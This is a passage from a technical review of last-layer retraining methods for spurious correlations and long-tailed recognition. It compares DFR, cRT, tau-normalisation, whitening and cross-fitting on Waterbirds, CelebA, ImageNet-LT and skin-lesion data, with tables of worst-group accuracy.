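A single split uses each example for only one of the two stages. Statisticians often avoid this by cross-fitting. The engineer would divide the training set into, say, five parts and train five extractors, each on a different four parts. Every example would then have features from an extractor that was not trained on it, and the last layer could use all 56 waterbirds on land instead of about 11.

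The difficulty is that the five sets of features don't share coordinates. For any invertible matrix A,

W h(x) = (W A⁻¹)(A h(x)),

so an extractor that outputs A h(x) can give exactly the same predictions as one that outputs h(x). Standard training has no reason to prefer the same version every time. Suppose one extractor puts the bird first and the background second, and another reverses them. With +1 for water and −1 for land, a waterbird on land has features (1, −1) from the first and (−1, 1) from the second. A linear layer without a constant that gives one of these a positive score must give the other a negative one. Pooling the features has made it impossible to classify both correctly, although either extractor would have been fine alone.

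Extractors that start from the same ImageNet weights may stay partly aligned, and a linear map between two feature spaces could also be fit using images that neither extractor trained on. A simpler solution is to fit a separate last layer for each extractor on its own left-out part and average the five networks' predictions. This uses every example both to train extractors and to fit a last layer, but each last layer is still fit on only about 11 waterbirds on land, and both training and prediction take five times as much compute. Training one final extractor on all the data would bring back the original problem, because no examples would be left out of its training.

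Nguyen et al., Qiu et al. and LaBonte et al. all fit each last layer to features from a single extractor, so their results don't show how well cross-fitting would work. Class probabilities are easier to cross-fit than features, since a probability of 0.3 for "waterbird" means the same thing whichever network produced it. An engineer could use cross-fitted probabilities to compute AFR's weights for the whole training set, though the last layer would still train on features of examples the extractor had already seen. Bayat et al. already use such probabilities in memorisation-aware training, but to train a whole network rather than just a last layer.

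## When seen data are enough, and when no split helps

An engineer doesn't need to split the training set if the feature extractor was trained on other data and then frozen. The training and test images of a group then have the same feature distribution, so the last layer can train on all 56 waterbirds on land. Choosing the penalty still requires examples that the last layer hasn't trained on, but ordinary cross-validation can supply them. Every fold uses the same extractor, so the features can be compared directly across folds.

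### Frozen pretrained extractors

Kirichenko and colleagues tried this kind of extractor by running DFR on the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 without fine-tuning it. The last layer, fitted on the validation set, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA. DFR on seen data with a fine-tuned extractor scored higher, at 90.2% and 80.7%. On these two datasets, adapting the features to the task helped worst-group accuracy more than keeping the retraining data unseen.

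The weakness on CelebA lies mainly in the features. When Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned the whole ImageNet network on the same group-balanced validation data, worst-group accuracy rose more on CelebA (to 84.4%) than on Waterbirds (to 89.3%). ImageNet has many classes of birds and none for hair colour, which may be why its features needed much more adjustment for CelebA.

More recent work often uses larger frozen extractors. *A²* (2026) runs DFR on features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Three of its benchmarks have no validation set, so the paper retrains the last layer on a group-balanced part of the training set and keeps 20% for tuning. It labels this version "DFR(Train)", but the images count as unseen here because the extractor was not trained on them for the task.

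The last layer can still learn a spurious correlation from unseen images. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) trains classifiers on frozen features from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP can also classify "zero-shot", without any training images, by choosing the class whose description best fits the image. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Living-17, a set of animal photographs, and BAR, a set of images of human actions with misleading backgrounds.

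| Classifier on frozen CLIP features | Living-17, ResNet-50 | Living-17, ViT-L/14 | BAR, ResNet-50 | BAR, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 38.0 | 48.0 | 74.4 | 81.7 |
| Standard training | 53.3 | 84.0 | 54.9 | 89.0 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 65.0 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 91.5 |

On BAR, standard training of the classifier lowered the smaller model's accuracy by almost 20 points compared with using no training images. The extractor was frozen, so it can't have memorised the training labels. The drop probably came from the classifier learning the correlation between actions and backgrounds. With the larger model, the same training raised accuracy by seven points, so the harm also depends on the features.

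These results all concern images. With a frozen language model, the task's training set should also be unseen, but the model's features may not be good enough for MultiNLI or CivilComments.

### Retraining for rare classes

Retraining the last layer on seen data had worked earlier in long-tailed recognition, where some classes have thousands of training images and others only a handful. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained networks in the standard way, froze the extractor and corrected only the classifier. One of their datasets, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 classes with 5 to 1,280 training images each. They measured accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of images from every class.

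Their sampling schemes draw an example from class j with probability

p_j = n_j^q / Σ_i n_i^q,

where n_j is the number of training images in the class. With q = 1 every image is equally likely, as in standard training, and with q = 0 every class is. Classifier retraining (cRT) starts a new last layer from random weights and trains it for ten epochs with q = 0, on the same images that trained the extractor.

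On ImageNet-LT with a ResNeXt-50, this raised overall accuracy from 44.4% to 49.5%. Accuracy rose from 7.7% to 27.0% on classes with fewer than 20 images, but fell from 65.9% to 61.5% on classes with more than 100. Retraining the extractor along with the classifier raised overall accuracy less, to 46.3%, or to 48.8% with a smaller learning rate.

Kang and colleagues also found that the classes with more images had longer weight vectors in the original last layer, which made the network predict those classes too readily. They corrected this without retraining by dividing each class's weights w_j by a power of their length:

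w_j → w_j / ‖w_j‖^τ.

At τ = 0 the vectors don't change, and at τ = 1 they all have the same length. Learnable weight scaling is a related method that fits one scaling factor per class on the training set, using class-balanced sampling. A third alternative, the nearest-class-mean classifier, drops the weights and assigns an image to the class whose average features are closest to the image's own.

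| Classifier | ImageNet-LT, ResNeXt-50 | iNaturalist 2018, ResNet-50 | Places-LT, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.4 | 65.8 | 30.2 |
| Nearest class mean | 47.3 | 63.1 | 36.4 |
| cRT | 49.5 | 67.6 | 36.7 |
| τ-normalised | 49.4 | 69.3 | 37.9 |
| Learnable weight scaling | 49.9 | 69.5 | 37.6 |

Rescaling did about as well as retraining on ImageNet-LT and slightly better on the other two datasets. This suggests that the original weights mostly pointed in useful directions but had the wrong lengths. Rescaling also leaves little room for overfitting, because it fits at most one number per class, while cRT fits 2,048 weights per class, even for classes that may have only five images. On the rarest classes of Places-LT, τ-normalisation reached 31.8% accuracy and cRT reached 24.9%.

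Later papers still use both approaches. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that class-balanced retraining improves accuracy on rare classes even when the first stage already corrects for class frequency. *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) prefers τ-normalisation, partly because it needs no extra training.

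Kang and colleagues did not retrain on held-out images, so their results don't rule out harm from memorisation. The results do show that retraining on seen data can improve the classifier when a class has only five images, too few to hold any out.

### Why rare classes differ from minority groups

These corrections mostly fail on spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues tested them on Waterbirds and CelebA, alongside last-layer retraining with equal sampling from every group. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

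| Method | Balanced by | Retraining data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | – | 74.9 ± 2.4 | 46.9 ± 2.8 |
| Learnable weight scaling | Class | Seen | 40.0 ± 8.1 | 35.6 ± 14.4 |
| cRT | Class | Seen | 74.5 ± 1.5 | 52.9 ± 6.0 |
| Group-balanced sampling | Group | Seen | 76.5 ± 1.2 | 56.1 ± 4.8 |
| Group-balanced sampling | Group | Held-out | 89.2 ± 1.0 | 67.7 ± 2.1 |

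Rescaling can't help much because it multiplies a class's bird weights and background weights by the same factor. The network may predict "waterbird" more or less often, but it relies on the background as much as before. With two classes, rescaling has no effect if the weight vectors are w and −w and there are no constant terms, because the network then predicts the first class whenever w·h(x) > 0, whatever positive factors the engineer applies.

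cRT can change the relative weights of bird and background, but class-balanced data give it little reason to. Nearly all the waterbirds it samples are still on water. A rare class needs the network to predict it more often, whereas a minority group needs the network to stop using a cue that works for most of the class.

Group-balanced sampling removes that cue's advantage, but on seen images it gained only 1.6 points on Waterbirds and nine on CelebA. The same procedure on held-out images scored about 13 and 12 points higher. As with DFR, the CelebA comparison is more informative because the held-out images gave better results with far fewer blond men.

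DFR on seen data did much better than sampling on seen data, and on CelebA it even beat sampling on held-out data. Kirichenko and colleagues credit subsampling for DFR's advantage, and Hill and colleagues found that the balancing method mattered for DFR with Swin-Tiny. But DFR also uses an ℓ1 penalty, tuning and averaging. LaBonte and colleagues did far better on CelebA with group-balanced sampling of held-out data and an ℓ2 penalty, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain the 67.7%.

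### Reducing memorisation in the first stage

If memorisation makes seen data unsafe, an engineer might prevent it with early stopping, augmentation or weight decay (an ℓ2 penalty on the whole network). No published experiment appears to vary these settings and then compare last layers fitted on seen and held-out data. The closest evidence comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who varied augmentation and weight decay but always retrained the last layer on validation data.

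| Dataset | Weight decay | Augmentation | Standard training | DFR on validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.001 | Yes | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| Waterbirds | 0.001 | No | 73.4 | 90.9 |
| Waterbirds | 0.01 | Yes | 24.1 | 88.0 |
| Waterbirds | 0.01 | No | 66.4 | 90.1 |
| CelebA | 0.0001 | Yes | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| CelebA | 0.0001 | No | 46.7 | 86.9 |
| CelebA | 0.001 | Yes | 44.3 | 86.2 |
| CelebA | 0.001 | No | 40.6 | 85.6 |

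Augmentation helped DFR in three of the four pairs, and stronger weight decay lowered its score in all four. Many of these differences are small, and several settings had only one run. The scores measure how useful the features were on new images, not how much the extractor had memorised. Stronger weight decay might therefore narrow the gap between seen and held-out data partly by making the held-out result worse.

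The Waterbirds network trained with strong weight decay and augmentation would be a good test of whether the last layer can be retrained on data the network has already seen. Its worst-group accuracy was 24.1%, and retraining the last layer on validation images raised it to 88.0%. If the network had not memorised the minority training images, retraining on them might have worked nearly as well.

The evidence for early stopping is also indirect. Nguyen and colleagues stopped a Waterbirds network after one epoch, when it had had little time to memorise individual images, and its features already supported a good last layer. However, they fitted that layer on held-out images. Their CelebA results suggest that stopping before the network fits every image may not be enough, because a last layer fitted on seen photographs did much worse than one fitted on held-out photographs, even though the network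 had not fitted most of the blond men.

*STaR-DRO* (2026) recommends treating weight decay as part of the robustness method, and often using stronger values when there are many groups or very small ones. This advice is for fine-tuning with a group-robust loss, so it doesn't settle whether an engineer can safely reuse the training set to retrain the last layer.

#### Whitening the features

One could also try to make the last layer less dependent on the spurious feature without changing the extractor. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, do this by whitening the features, which removes correlations between them and gives every direction the same variance. Let λ_k be the variance of the original features along their k-th principal direction, and v_k the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it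 to unit variance. In these terms, the maximum-margin classifier minimises

Σ v_k² / λ_k

while keeping every margin at 1 or more. Using a high-variance direction is cheap, so the classifier favours the background if the background varies more than the bird. Whitening makes all the λ_k equal and removes that preference.

With class-balanced logistic regression on features from fine-tuned networks, whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and 23.6 points over standardised ones. On MultiNLI it made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues suggest this may be because negation words are not a high-variance feature and the classifier needs them for the task. Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, but not significantly on CelebA or MultiNLI.

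Whitening could make seen data riskier in one respect, because it also enlarges rare features. Suppose a memorised feature appears in all 56 seen waterbirds on land and in no other training image. Scaled to unit variance, this feature separates those 56 images from the rest by about 9.3 units, while a noise-free bird feature separates the two classes by 2.4. On a group-balanced subset the gaps are 2.3 and 2.0, so balancing the groups before scaling removes most of the problem. Holstege and colleagues warn of a similar inflation of noise when the number of features is close to the number of examples, and limit it by adjusting the estimated variances.

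### When the extractor has not learned the core feature

Held-out data can keep the last layer from relying on memorised features, but they can't supply a core feature that the extractor lacks. On Waterbirds, DFR with validation images reached only 53.9% worst-group accuracy when the ResNet-50 started from random weights, compared with 88.7% on frozen ImageNet features.

Average accuracy shows the same weakness. Before retraining, the network trained from scratch averaged 88.0% but failed on almost all of its worst group, so it relied heavily on the background. After DFR on the validation set, the average was only 62.6%, because the last layer used the background less and had little other information to use. The small training set is probably the cause, since DFR did well without pretraining on CelebA, a much larger dataset.

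A perfect correlation can prevent the network from learning the core feature even when data are plentiful. Each image in MNIST-CIFAR, the hardest of Kirichenko and colleagues' composite datasets, shows a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck, and the label is the vehicle. When one digit always appeared with cars and the other with trucks in the training images, a ResNet-20 trained from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

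Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of the network trained on the full composites, using balanced, unseen composites. For comparison, they trained another network on the digits alone and refitted its last layer the same way. The digit network scored 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%, and the network trained on the full composites did about as well. That network had learned almost nothing about vehicles beyond what a digit network's features happen to capture, so no choice of retraining data could have fixed this.

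The comparison also shows that a high score after retraining doesn't prove the network learned the relevant features from its original training data. On composites of digits and clothing, the digit-only network reached 92.1%, and the network trained with a perfect correlation did no better. The second network's features were good enough to tell coats from dresses, but not necessarily because it had trained on the clothing.

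Sometimes retraining the last layer recovers only part of the lost accuracy, because the features contain much of the core information but not all of it. On ColorMNIST, where the colour of a digit is the spurious feature, standard training with a perfect correlation again gave 0% worst-group accuracy. DFR on validation data raised this to 77.3%, compared with 91.6% when the correlation was 95% and 94.5% for a network trained without any correlation.

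Even a large retraining set may not overcome such limits. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on 1.2 million pictures whose original textures had been removed. On test images where shape and texture conflict, the share of predictions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on the altered pictures gave 81.4%. The pictures came from ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't test unseen objects, but a shortage of examples can hardly explain a difference that large.

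### Skin lesions with coloured patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesion photographs show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They then retrained the last layer on 60 validation images from each group.

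| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 ± 0.8 | 77.7 ± 2.4 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 95.8 ± 1.4 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 ± 1.4 | 85.8 ± 1.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 ± 5.2 | 98.6 ± 0.7 |

Le and colleagues report that retraining raises worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one that was worst before retraining. After retraining, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%, so the gain under the usual definition is 13 points rather than 21.

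They argue that DFR still relies partly on the patches. Its last layer gave zero weight to 96% of the features, but heat maps showed that some of the remaining ones responded to both lesions and patches. One responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but switched to the patch when there was one. If a feature were the sum of a lesion signal and a patch signal, the last layer could use another feature to subtract the patch signal. It can't correct a feature that switches, because that feature no longer contains the lesion signal when a patch is present.

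The accuracies also suggest other problems. Before retraining, a pasted patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions, so the patches don't explain why the network missed so many of these lesions. Class imbalance could explain it, since the training set has 7.5 benign images for every malignant one. If so, retraining on balanced classes would make the network predict "malignant" more often, raising accuracy on malignant lesions and lowering it on benign ones, as happened here.

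The pasted patches may also have introduced a new spurious feature. After retraining, benign lesions were easier to classify with a real patch, and malignant lesions were easier with a pasted one. The last layer could have learned to tell real patches from pasted ones, because every patch on a malignant retraining image was pasted. Holding the images out of the extractor's training would not prevent this.

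Le and colleagues leave open whether the features or the logistic regression is at fault. A shortage of data could also be the cause, since there were only 240 retraining images for 2,048 features. Refitting the last layer on many more balanced images would help identify the cause. If accuracy leveled off well below that of a network trained without the patches, the features would be the more likely cause.

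### Using features from earlier layers

The core feature might be missing from the last layer's inputs but present earlier in the network. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore retrain a linear classifier on features from all layers. They first fit it on balanced validation data, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero, then keep the features with the largest weights and fit a new classifier to those.

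| Dataset | DFR | All-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 88.6 ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.9 ± 0.5 |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | 67.3 ± 2.6 | 69.7 ± 1.8 |

The gain on CelebA is the clearest, but it only brings the method level with the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained from the last layer's features. The gain on HAM10000 is within the variation between runs, and accuracy on Waterbirds fell by two points. Most of the selected features also came from the later layers, so these networks had discarded little that the method could recover. Giving the classifier more features also has a drawback, because it must choose among them using the same few minority images.

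Hameed and colleagues add that balanced data did not improve their results unless the data were also new to the network. They give no figures for this comparison, but it suggests that seen data are not always enough, even with access to earlier layers.

Retraining more than the last layer is less promising. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last two layers from scratch on balanced validation data, accuracy stayed at 93.1% on Waterbirds and fell from 88.3% to 87.2% on CelebA. Retraining the last block gave 90.7% and 83.0%, and retraining the whole network gave 35.6% and 77.8%. The validation sets were too small to replace what those layers had learned.

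### Held-out sets without enough minority examples

Good features and unseen data aren't enough if the held-out set contains almost no minority examples. If a group has n training examples and each enters the split with probability p, the chance that the split contains none of them is (1 − p)^n. For the 56 waterbirds on land and a split of one twentieth, the chance of getting none is about 6%, and the chance of getting at most one is about 22%. Splitting each group separately avoids this but requires group labels.

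If a group is missing from all the available data, neither reusing the data nor splitting it can supply that group. The engineer can collect examples or make them, though making them risks introducing artefacts, as the pasted patches show. Another option is to use what a pretrained model already represents. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses linear structure in the features of vision-language models to reduce their dependence on the background. It reports nearly the same robustness on Waterbirds whether the background matches the bird in 95% or 100% of the training images.
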